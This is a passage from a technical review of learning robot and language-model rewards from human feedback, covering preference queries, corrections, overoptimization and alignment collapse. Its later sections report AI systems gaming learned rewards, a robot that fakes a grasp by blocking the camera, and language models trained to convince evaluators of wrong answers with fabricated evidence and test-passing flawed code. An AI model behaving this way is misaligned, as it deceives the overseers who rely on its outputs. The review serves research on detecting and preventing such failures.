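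Five demonstrations in one layout can't easily separate these two weights. If the rival system, like DemPref, used the formula that leaves out $Z(w)$, the formula might also have produced this kind of error. Under that formula, a large distance from the block counts as evidence that the person cares about the block, even if every sensible route would have kept that distance.

Palan and colleagues had matched the two systems by checking that a simulated teacher would get a similarly accurate reward from either. However, the simulated demonstrations came from a planning program, and people at a keyboard do worse, so a better controller might have narrowed the gap. The results support adding comparisons to demonstrations. But nobody in the study used comparisons without a demonstration, so the evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of comparisons needed still comes from simulated users.

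### Questions that people can answer

One participant complained that it was hard to tell what the comparisons were asking. Part of the reason may be the rule that chose them, volume removal. Updating the belief on an answer $q$ shrinks its total from 1 to $P(q)$, the probability that the robot had given to that answer, before the robot rescales it. The rule picks the question with the largest expected fall:

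$$\sum_q P(q)\,\big(1 - P(q)\big) = 1 - \sum_q P(q)^2.$$

With two possible answers, this is at most 0.5. It reaches 0.5 whenever the robot assigns both answers equal probability, so two identical clips count as an optimal question.

The formula for information gain, the rule that Bıyık and colleagues put in its place, is

$$I = H(q \mid Q, b) - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\big[H(q \mid Q, w)\big].$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty, in bits, about the answer to question $Q$ given its belief $b$. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights $w$, which comes only from the person's own wavering. To see the difference, take a robot that thinks the person cares either only about speed or only about height, with equal probability. It can ask about four pairs of clips:

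| Features of the two clips (speed, height) | Volume removed | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.527 | 0.473 |
| (6, 0) and (0, 6) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

Volume removal does not favour any of these pairs over the others. Information gain strongly favours the last pair, where one clip is much faster and the other much higher, so people who value speed and people who value height would both find the choice easy.

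Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with people. Fifteen participants taught a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 taught the physical Fetch arm. Each answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. They rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). On the two simulated tasks, those questions also included significantly fewer pairs that participants said they could not tell apart.

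It is less certain whether easier questions led to a better robot. Participants preferred the behaviour learned through information gain on both simulated tasks (p < 0.05), but Bıyık and colleagues skipped this test on the Fetch arm because computing the best movement for each learned reward would have taken too long.

The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. The designer sets a minimum expected gain for each question, in bits, and the robot stops once no remaining question reaches its minimum. With a minimum of 0.1 bits for every question, for instance, it would ask the third question in the table but not the second. Bıyık and colleagues prove that stopping at this point is optimal in expectation. The designer still has to decide how many bits justify taking a minute of someone's time.

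Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, point out that choosing clips by information gain has a drawback late in teaching, because it favours clips that the robot cannot yet rank. Suppose the robot has almost learned that a person cares only about the first of two features. It can already predict that the person would like a clip with feature values (1, 0), so it shows (0, 1) and (0, −1), which both score zero. The estimate keeps improving, but the person sees only mediocre clips and concludes that the robot isn't learning. Dennler and colleagues sample clips around the best behaviour found so far, group them by similarity and show one from the middle of each group. People who taught a robot arm to hand over objects, and a small social robot to make expressive gestures, preferred this method to the alternatives.

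Other recent work also tries to make the questions easier. Participants in the user study of *CRED* (2026) answered only six comparisons per task and found its questions less mentally demanding than those of rival methods. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) responds to the complaint about unclear questions by testing a sentence, shown before the comparisons, that names the feature the robot is unsure about. For example, a robot carrying coffee may be unsure whether to avoid a laptop.

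### Pushing the arm

Someone standing next to a robot can also correct it by moving its arm. The correction shows what was wrong with one part of a movement, without requiring the person to demonstrate the rest. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) combines corrections with demonstrations and preference comparisons. It uses a neural network as the reward model, so nobody has to choose features.

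There are too many possible pushes to add up, so Mehta and Losey compare the corrected stretch of movement $\xi_c$ with just two kinds of alternative. One is the stretch $\xi_r$ that the robot was going to perform. The other is a set of smooth random distortions $\hat\xi_c$ of the correction itself. With $R$ for total predicted reward and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(\xi_c) - R(\xi_r)\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(\xi_c) - R(\hat\xi_c)\big)\big].$$

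Demonstrations use only the second term, and comparisons use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The distortions provide many training examples from a single push, but the network also learns from them that every deviation is a little worse, including ones the person would not have minded.

A planning program then computes the movement with the highest predicted reward, so the robot does not have to learn the movement by trial and error while someone stands beside it.

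Fifteen people tested the method on a Franka arm. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep its distance from them, and five to scoop and pour. Each person used four methods and gave each one six pieces of feedback. The new method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. Behavioural cloning and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning received six demonstrations each, and the Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues received two demonstrations and four comparisons.

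The new method had significantly lower regret than the Atari method and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on all three tasks. It significantly outperformed behavioural cloning only on the task of keeping its distance. Participants thought it had learned the task better than the other methods had, but they did not significantly prefer it to cloning for future use (p = 0.353). They also did not rate it as easier or particularly like giving several kinds of feedback.

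The study had five participants per task, and the other methods were at a disadvantage. The Atari method was designed for thousands of comparisons but received four. Participants also waited more than 15 minutes in total with the Atari method and with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, compared with about 10 minutes with the other two methods, which may have affected the ratings. The new method differed from the others in its reward model and planner as well as its feedback, so the study cannot show how much the corrections contributed.

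A simulation by Mehta and Losey better isolates the effect of combining kinds of feedback. They gave each version of their method six pieces of feedback from a simulated person, and the version that used all three kinds had lower regret than any version that used one or two. Corrections were the most useful single kind. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing, because the person gives each correction in response to what the robot has just learned but gives all the demonstrations before it has learned anything.

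### Features that nobody thought of

Mehta and Losey also tested how well DemPref learns when the designer overlooks a feature. Each of 500 simulated people cared, to varying degrees, about an arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. When DemPref was given all three features, it learned the task better than the neural network did. When one was missing, it did worse than the network, and its performance declined as it received more answers.

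The robot could interpret each answer only in terms of the features it already had. If a person chooses a clip because the arm stays away from the ball, and the arm is also higher in that clip, a robot that has no feature involving the ball infers that the person prefers a higher arm, and more answers make it more confident in this wrong explanation.

The Fetch study could not have exposed this problem, because the robot's three features matched the three goals that Palan and colleagues had given participants. In the later study, Bıyık and colleagues asked people to rank the features before answering, to keep their answers consistent. Both studies therefore show that people can convey the importance of features that a designer has already identified. How often people's own wishes for a robot would fit such a list is still unknown.

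### Improving large pretrained policies

Recent work on the second approach often starts from a vision-language-action model, a large policy pretrained on recordings of many robot tasks, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) improved one such model, π0.5, with a new kind of comparison. The annotator names the respects in which attempts can differ, such as speed or hygiene, and picks the better attempt in each. Choosing which attempt is better overall can be confusing. For example, when putting toast on a plate, the robot may grab the toast with its fingers in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another.

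A single reward model learns from all these answers. It receives the name of the respect, $l$, as text along with the video, and predicts

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid l) = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1 \mid l) - r(\tau_2 \mid l)\big),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model applied to one respect at a time. The policy then learns to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with their scores written into the instruction. When the robot is working, the operator writes in high scores, and the policy produces the kind of movement that went with high scores in training. Between rounds of training the robot makes new attempts for the annotators to judge.

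The table gives success rates in per cent from about 20 trials per method. There were about as many overall comparisons as separate judgements, except for the shorts, where collecting that many comparisons would have taken too long.

| Task | Imitation | Imitation, with successful attempts added | Overall comparisons | Comparisons by named respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 68 | 65 | 77 | 94 |
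| Plating toast | 15 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| Folding shorts | 10 | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 33 | 29 | 19 | 81 |
| Average | 31 | 37 | 34 | 75 |

The cube task favours the new method because the choice of bowl was one of the named respects, so the operator could ask for it. Without that task, the new method averages 73 per cent and the best alternative 40 per cent, which is still a large difference.

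It is less clear that the improvement came from letting people name the respects in which they compared attempts. Annotators chose their own labels only for the toast task, where they came up with 41 over 295 pairs of attempts. Torne and colleagues fixed the list in advance for the other three tasks. Success also depends heavily on how the policy uses the scores. In a simulated task of sorting two objects, the method succeeded 84 per cent of the time, but this fell to 18 per cent when the researchers averaged the same scores into one number and used it to weight the imitation. Overall comparisons reached 79 per cent on that task when the policy was trained in the original way.

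Each judgement took a little over half as long as an overall comparison, because the annotator watches each pair of videos only once. An annotator making five judgements per pair would therefore spend roughly 2.7 times as long on each pair as one making a single overall comparison.

*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) criticizes an earlier method for needing pairs of attempts made under the same conditions, which is impractical outside a simulator. Its own method learns from the moments when a person takes over from the robot. Torne and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing attempts with different starting layouts, but an annotator may then give the robot credit for an easy start.

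In the peeling experiments, Lin and colleagues used ratings instead of comparisons. They first trained a policy on 50 to 200 demonstrations. An expert then scored whole peels from 0 to 9 and labelled their thickness at half-second intervals, and the team trained a reward model on the scores and labels. Finally, they trained a small second network to adjust the policy's movements by imitating the demonstrations, with more weight on the highly rated moments.

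The robot succeeded on all five apples, up from three, and all five potatoes, up from four. With so few trials, the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. The average quality score for apples rose more clearly, from 3.8 to 7.1. Both kinds of rating seem to have been necessary, since the robot could not peel any of the five apples when trained on the overall scores alone. Conventional reinforcement learning from the same recordings and reward model also failed on every apple.

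*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses no comparisons. Its policy learns from demonstrations labelled with how the person did the task, such as where they grasped an object. Further training on unlabelled demonstrations of a new task made the robot better at the task but less responsive to requests for a particular way of doing it. A recogniser trained on the labelled demonstrations counters this by labelling the new ones automatically. On a real robot, this raised the share of trials in which the robot followed the requested preference from 52.5 to 92.5 per cent. The recogniser can only supply the kinds of label it was trained on, so here too somebody has to decide beforehand which differences matter.

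## Experiments on reward hacking and deceived evaluators

A policy can earn a high learned reward for bad behaviour in two ways. It may exploit an error in the reward model, which predicts that people would like something they would reject, or it may exploit an error in people's own judgement, so that they like behaviour that is actually bad. Showing the behaviour to an annotator separates the two cases. If the annotator rejects it, the reward model is wrong, and the rejection can be used to correct it in the next round of training. If the annotator approves, the approval adds another incorrect label to the training data.

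### Early labels and frozen reward models

In one of their 2017 ablations, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, then trained the agent on the resulting reward model. This exposed errors in the model. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

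A beginner at Pong misses almost every ball, so the early clips probably showed many points lost and very few won. A reward model trained on comparisons of such clips can learn to penalize misses without learning to reward scoring. An endless rally would then get the highest possible reward, even though it adds nothing to the real score.

For each of their nine Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though its reward model had learned from both good and bad play and was fully trained from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the score collapsed.

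The likely reason is that the comparisons covered only the behaviour of one earlier agent. Over 50 million steps, a new agent tries many things the earlier one never did, and the reward model's scores are unreliable for behaviour unlike anything in the compared clips. If a score is too high, the agent learns to repeat that behaviour, like the diving robot in the earlier example.

Ibarz and colleagues point to badly timed rewards as one source of such errors. Their reward models matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, the length of a clip. Annotators judge each clip as a whole, so the model may also reward the moments just before the agent scores a point. In some games, an agent can collect this early reward repeatedly without ever scoring.

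Fresh labels can correct an error like this because the more time the agent spends exploiting it, the more often the annotator sees it. Under the 2018 schedule, the annotator compared about five pairs of clips per 100,000 steps near the end of training. If the agent spends 2 per cent of its time on a loophole, about 4 per cent of random pairs include it, or one comparison every 500,000 steps. If it spends half its time there, three-quarters of the pairs include it, or nearly four comparisons every 100,000 steps.

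Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback, and concluded that online feedback effectively prevents it in Atari games. Temporary hacking still occurred during online training, when the score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially if the labels contained mistakes. This is harmless in a game, but a physical robot could do damage before new labels corrected its behavior.

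Most of these runs also used a synthetic annotator, which the agent cannot fool. Even with online feedback, human annotators taught the agent the wrong goal in Breakout and Pong.

### How far a policy can go

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the quality of a language model's answers changes as the model is optimized further against a frozen reward model. Human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the true measure of quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models were trained on 90,000 of them.

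The team used two ways of optimising. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers to each prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The distance from the original policy is $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold reward, counted from the original policy's average, closely followed these curves:

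$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

A larger $\alpha$ means that quality rises faster at first, and a larger $\beta$ means that it turns down sooner. Each method has its own values. For best-of-$n$, the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so with illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ the peak is at $d = 2.5$. Because KL is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for this method, the distance translates into a number of answers:

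| Answers per prompt | KL | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

Best-of-$n$ is fairly safe in this example because it would take an impractically large number of answers to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because its KL keeps growing as training continues. Its curve peaks at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$.

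Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the original policy had the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from that policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on the training settings.

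Gao and colleagues attribute the curve's downturn mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, as in the Atari games. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Independent noise in the predicted reward would not by itself make quality fall. Suppose the predicted reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 above average is then 1 better on average, so quality still rises, but by half as much as predicted.

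Their formula also estimates the benefit of fresh labels. If training covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold reward is $\beta d \log k$ higher than after a single round. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a single round has lost all its gain by $d = 7.4$, while four rounds over the same distance gain 5.1. This assumes that every new reward model predicts gold reward as well as the first, which the team did not test.

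Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, but later work found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward, the formula for reinforcement learning also fit the results of these methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

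Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on counselling and short-story writing, two tasks where no program can check the answer. The reward model for counselling was trained on psychologists' preferences. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the score on an outside counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, and the score on a writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end of training, about 60 per cent of counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

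This kind of repetition is hard to correct with ordinary comparisons. A psychologist choosing between two replies has little reason to reject one for starting with "Okay", because the repetition only shows across many replies. Baldo and colleagues also tried training on longer exchanges, in which the reward model could see up to three of the policy's earlier replies, but the benchmark score still rose and then fell.

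### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

A reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that people have labelled many times. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studies models that fit the comparisons by relying on features that merely accompany good behaviour. On three benchmark tasks, this reliance prevented rewards learned from preferences from producing the desired behaviour. The paper stresses the importance of how designers choose which inputs to include or leave out, and of how they handle noisy or biased answers.

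*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a similar confusion in the video game CoinRun. In levels where the coin is always on the right, an agent can learn to run to the right instead of learning to get the coin. A reward model could make the same mistake, and collecting more comparisons from those levels would not help expose it.

Online feedback would not help either, as long as the levels stayed the same. The agent would run to the right and get the coin, and the annotators would approve. The mistake would appear only once the coin was moved. The Atari result may therefore be too encouraging, because those agents were trained and tested in the same unchanging games.

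### When retraining makes the errors worse

Developers of language models often apply new feedback in rounds, retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that this can lead to alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting data reinforces them. Standard training treats the current reward model as fixed and ignores how the policy's answers will affect the next one.

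They derive the term that standard training leaves out. In the simplest case, where the reward model $r_\phi$ learns to match a true value $U$, an approximate version of it is

$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y) \rVert^2 .$$

Adding this to the reward lowers the reward for any answer $y$ that the reward model overrates, and lowers it more if retraining could easily change the answer's score. $U$ is unknown in practice, so the paper also proposes using the change in an answer's score between two successive versions of the reward model as a substitute. If retraining lowered the score, the answer was probably overrated.

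They first tested this in a simulation where the true reward was a narrow peak in a ten-dimensional space. The reward was 10 at the centre and less than 1 at a distance of 3.5. In each of 4,000 rounds, the reward model received the correct values of five new points. The standard policy approached the peak and then drifted away, even though every label was right. With the extra term, calculated from the true reward, the policy reached the peak.

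The simulation shows that fresh, accurate labels are not always enough, but its reward model was small and had little training data. It had two layers of 32 units and trained on only the latest 50 points, so each point dropped out after ten rounds. Ibarz and colleagues kept every comparison. Gauthier and colleagues also found that a larger reward model could make standard retraining work substantially better.

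Their test with language models used a policy with about 1 billion parameters and a simulated annotator. Another language model compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions. Excluding ties, the version that consulted the annotator's preferences beat standard retraining in 63 per cent of cases, and the practical version did so in 55 per cent. The practical version's result had a one-sided p-value of 0.029, which would be just above 0.05 in a two-sided test. These comparisons show that the correction helped, but they do not show that standard retraining had collapsed.

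The correction makes the policy take into account its own influence on the next reward, the ability that worried Armstrong and colleagues. This ability is harmless as long as the labels follow a true reward that the policy cannot change. But if an answer fooled the annotators, its score would rise after retraining, and the practical version of the correction would give that answer a bonus.

### Corrections during training

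Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, update the reward model throughout training without new human labels. Their reward model also estimates the average score of the policy's answers to each prompt. They treat answers that score well above this estimate as good examples and those well below it as bad ones, and train the reward model to separate the two further. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3 per cent. A new policy trained with the improved reward model won 54.2 per cent of comparisons on a standard test, up from 51.7 per cent with the original reward model.

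The gain in accuracy was smaller when the policy stayed fixed, which suggests that a changing policy supplies more useful examples. But if the reward model overrates an answer, that answer joins the good examples it is trained on, so the method has no obvious way to discover a loophole. The process can also be fragile. When Wang's team replaced the learned estimate with the plain average score of the sampled answers, accuracy fell below 70 per cent.

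Baldo and colleagues bring in a judgement from outside the reward model, though it comes from other language models. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 recent responses every five training steps, along with their predicted rewards. It looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour and writes at most one new penalty, in plain words. A smaller language model checks every response against the current list, and the reward becomes

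$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_j h_j(x,y),$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows pattern $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. A reply with a predicted reward of 1.4 that triggers two penalties ends up with 0.4, less than a plainer reply with 0.9. Once a pattern no longer appears in the responses, its penalty leaves the list.

At the end of training, the counselling score was 3.80 with penalties and 3.37 without, and the writing score was 60.5 with penalties and 54.8 without. Stopping the run without penalties at its peak counselling score of 3.69 would have recovered most of the difference in counselling, but a developer can only find that peak with a benchmark more reliable than the reward model. About half of the counselling gain over the last quarter of training came from one of the benchmark's five scales, which rates whether replies sound natural and unrepetitive. The gain in clinical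 accuracy was much smaller.

The team then tried to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new pairs and added them to the original 30,000 examples. Each new pair had a highly rated reply free of the known patterns and a reply that showed at least one. Accuracy on the test set hardly changed, rising from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. When a policy was trained on the new reward model, its benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the patterns the policy exploited were new. Adding penalties during training still helped.

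This does not refute the Atari result, because Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model only once, on pairs that a program had assembled, and then froze it again, while Ibarz and colleagues kept collecting comparisons. But it shows that closing the known loopholes can leave many others. Correction throughout training still looks like the best defence against errors in a reward model, but it depends on a person or program recognising bad behaviour when it appears.

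### A grasp that only looked right

In the 2017 post that announced the backflip, OpenAI also described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

The evaluator saw a flat picture and approved the false grasp. A reward model that gave it a high reward correctly predicted the evaluator's answer, so more comparisons from the same camera would have confirmed that judgment. The team could fix this easily only because someone had noticed it. They added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The false grasp is a physical example of the problem that Lang and colleagues analyse mathematically, in which annotators see only part of what happened.

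### Language models that convince without being correct

A wrong answer in text can be much harder to spot than an empty hand on camera, and there is no camera angle to correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes language models better at passing off wrong answers as correct. They used two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

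The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

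Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who knew Python then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. They earned more for correct verdicts, and had three minutes for a question and ten for a program. The share of correct answers barely changed, but the evaluators' verdicts did:

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
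|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators made more mistakes after training than they would have by guessing at random.

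Depending on the setting, between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators cannot explain the result. They did not try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The trained models made up more convincing evidence, picked out misleading passages and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the model's program before training passed 58 per cent of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test. After training, its program passed only 27 per cent of the official tests but all of the evaluator's.

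The evaluators had limited time, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read. The findings therefore concern people who, like many annotators, cannot check everything. They also come from only two tasks and fairly small models, and the programming result doesn't involve a learned reward model.

Detecting the problem from inside the model was also difficult. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but was little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct a reward function from how a model's answers changed during training, and look for the features behind its hacking. They report a precision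 above 90 per cent, but the method starts from a set of answers that somebody has already recognised as hacked, and deceived evaluators would have trouble supplying such a set.

More labels of the same kind cannot fix this. Suppose annotators prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward 0.41 higher for the wrong answer. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of that estimate is 0.20, so the reward model might still score the correct answer higher by chance, but with 10,000 the standard error falls to 0.02 and the reward model will almost certainly score the wrong answer higher. Collecting feedback online does not help either, because annotators approve the new behaviour each time they see it. The same would be true of flattery if users prefer it.

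The labels have to come from an evaluator who can see more, with a second camera, more time or a reliable test. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on actual correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

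## Language models in experiments and after release

Language models can learn from human judgement much as the Hopper learned its backflip. A prompt $x$ replaces the observation, and a written answer $y$ replaces the clip. The policy is the language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Annotators read several answers to the same prompt and say which is best.

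### From clips to answers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained their models in three steps, which Liu and colleagues describe as the standard framework:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. This is behavioural cloning under another name, supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, annotators rank them, and a reward model trains on the resulting comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.
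3. The model practises on more prompts by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its reward.

In the third step, the policy $\pi$ also pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from step 1. The full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2 and the policy has become 20 times as likely to write a certain answer as it was at the start. The penalty is $0.2 \ln 20$, or 0.6, so a score of 2.0 counts as only 1.4. An answer that scores 1.5 and has not become any more likely is now worth more.

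Christiano and colleagues used no such penalty, because their agents started from random settings and had no behavior worth preserving. A language model has already learned to write from a huge amount of text, so its first answers are worth comparing, and training on a flawed reward could ruin that skill.

Unlike in the Atari experiments, the demonstrations usually train only the policy, and the labels tend to arrive in a few large batches, with the reward model frozen between batches. In the work of Ouyang and colleagues, the demonstrations affect the reward model only indirectly, because it starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model and the team shifts its scores so that the demonstrations average zero.

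### Online and offline labels in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tested whether new labels need to be collected as the policy changes. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue passages from books, either cheerfully or with vivid description, and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Annotators chose the best of four answers, which makes better use of the time spent reading the prompt.

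In the offline version, annotators judged only the original model's answers, while in the online version they kept judging answers from the current policy, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. Collecting labels online made no difference on the style tasks. With 5,000 labels each, the offline model won 50 per cent of comparisons with the online model on cheerfulness and 48 per cent on description.

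Summarization took more labels, and the model trained online did better on it. The table shows how often annotators preferred the model trained online with 60,000 labels to alternatives.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 labels, offline | 64% | 65% |
| 30,000 labels, online | 40% | 62% |
| 15,000 labels, online | 79% | 47% |
| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
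| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The paper's introduction gives the first figure for Reddit posts as 71 per cent, not 64. Whichever figure is right, much of the result may be due to chance. On Reddit posts, the model with 30,000 labels beat the one with 60,000 by 60 to 40, and there is no obvious reason why fewer labels would help. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that results vary a lot between training runs and that repeating runs with human annotators is expensive.

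The last two rows show that annotators liked the model's summaries much better than the reference summaries, but liked the opening sentences of the text better still. The model had learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71 per cent of the time from Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time from news articles. Copied sentences are usually true, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators checked accuracy quickly by looking for copying. On Reddit summaries, the annotators made the same choice as the researchers only 46 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and the researchers agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time.

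With online collection, the reward model might already have trained on a careless annotator's labels by the time the researchers could identify that person. A bug in any part of the system also stopped the whole system. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting labels in batches, training the reward model on each batch and freezing it while the policy trains. The team then collects new labels on the new policy's answers.

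### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues used their three steps to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors as annotators. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. Comparisons from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping each prompt's comparisons in the same batch solved the problem.

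The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3 got a prompt designed to make it follow instructions.

GPT-3 without fine-tuning is easy to outperform, so the model that stopped after step 1 is a better baseline for measuring what comparisons add to demonstrations. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to that model 73 per cent of the time. A separate group of annotators, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

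Training made the model worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage. Mixing in some of the original pretraining reduced this decline. Most of the comparisons covered answers from the step 1 model, and only some covered answers from later policies, so InstructGPT is mainly evidence for what offline labels can do.

### Weekly rounds

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) left out the demonstrations and repeated the other steps. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model at Anthropic and chose between two replies at each turn. The first collection had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from attempts to provoke harmful replies. For the next 54,000 comparisons, a first reward model filtered the replies, usually by picking the best of 16. The team collected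 the last 22,000 over about five weeks, updating the policy and reward model roughly once a week.

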